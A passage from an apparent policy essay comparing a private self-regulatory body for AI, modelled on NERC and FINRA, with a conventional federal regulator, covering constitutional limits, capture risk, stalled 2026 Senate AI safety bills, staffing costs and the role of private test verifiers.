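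Morgan thinks the Constitution forbids the independence that is one of Thomas's main reasons for wanting a private body. Thomas writes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so only a private board could protect AI rules from political pressure.

The Cato Institute argues that strong federal control makes a private regulator easier to defend in court but also brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Cato would leave research, testing and audits to private bodies, but would require a public agency to make or promptly review any decision to punish a company or keep it out of the market.

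This division would suit agent networks reasonably well. A private body could draft a rule on retries for an agency to approve, and the agency could decide whether to ban an operator. Emergency isolation could not wait for an agency's decision, but isolation that lasted only a few hours and was quickly reviewed by an official would be easier to defend than expulsion without review.

### The case for an ordinary regulator

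A federal agency that wrote the rules itself would avoid several of these problems. Its officials would be publicly appointed, so nobody could object that Congress had given public power to a private body. Companies would be obeying the government instead of making agreements with their competitors. People harmed by agents could comment on a draft on the same terms as the companies running the agents, and the draft would not then have to pass an industry vote.

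An AI body would also be more vulnerable to capture than NERC. Thomas estimates that it might have about a dozen members, each with outsized political influence. Even NERC, with many more members and a strong overseer, often needed federal orders before it wrote difficult rules.

In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would have directly imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That same week Senator Ted Cruz blocked Senator Mark Warner's separate AI safety bill, which needed unanimous consent to pass (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

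These setbacks support Covino's doubts about passing direct regulation. But the executive order for a private body also stalled, so there is little evidence yet that self-regulation is easier to enact.

Supporters of a private body reply that the government cannot hire the right people or act quickly enough. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year. He concedes that Congress could let an agency pay such salaries, charge the industry and skip some of the usual procedures, but says that Congress has never given a direct regulator these advantages. This claim is too strong, because bank supervisors such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency collect fees from banks and pay their staff above normal civil service rates, though far less than $1 million.

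The grid offers some support for the argument about speed. NERC wrote its first data center standards much faster than Europe wrote its cybersecurity code, though NERC had a federal deadline and borrowed a lot of the text. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) also argues that AI moves too fast for conventional federal rulemaking. A year earlier, the same publication ran an argument for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies.

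The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* gives a better reason to involve private verifiers. Many of the necessary tests do not exist yet, and several competing organizations may invent them faster than one government laboratory. This reason applies only to developing tests, not to making rules or punishing violations. An agency could use private verifiers and still avoid the conflict of interest in the FRONTIER Act by assigning a verifier to each company and billing the company.
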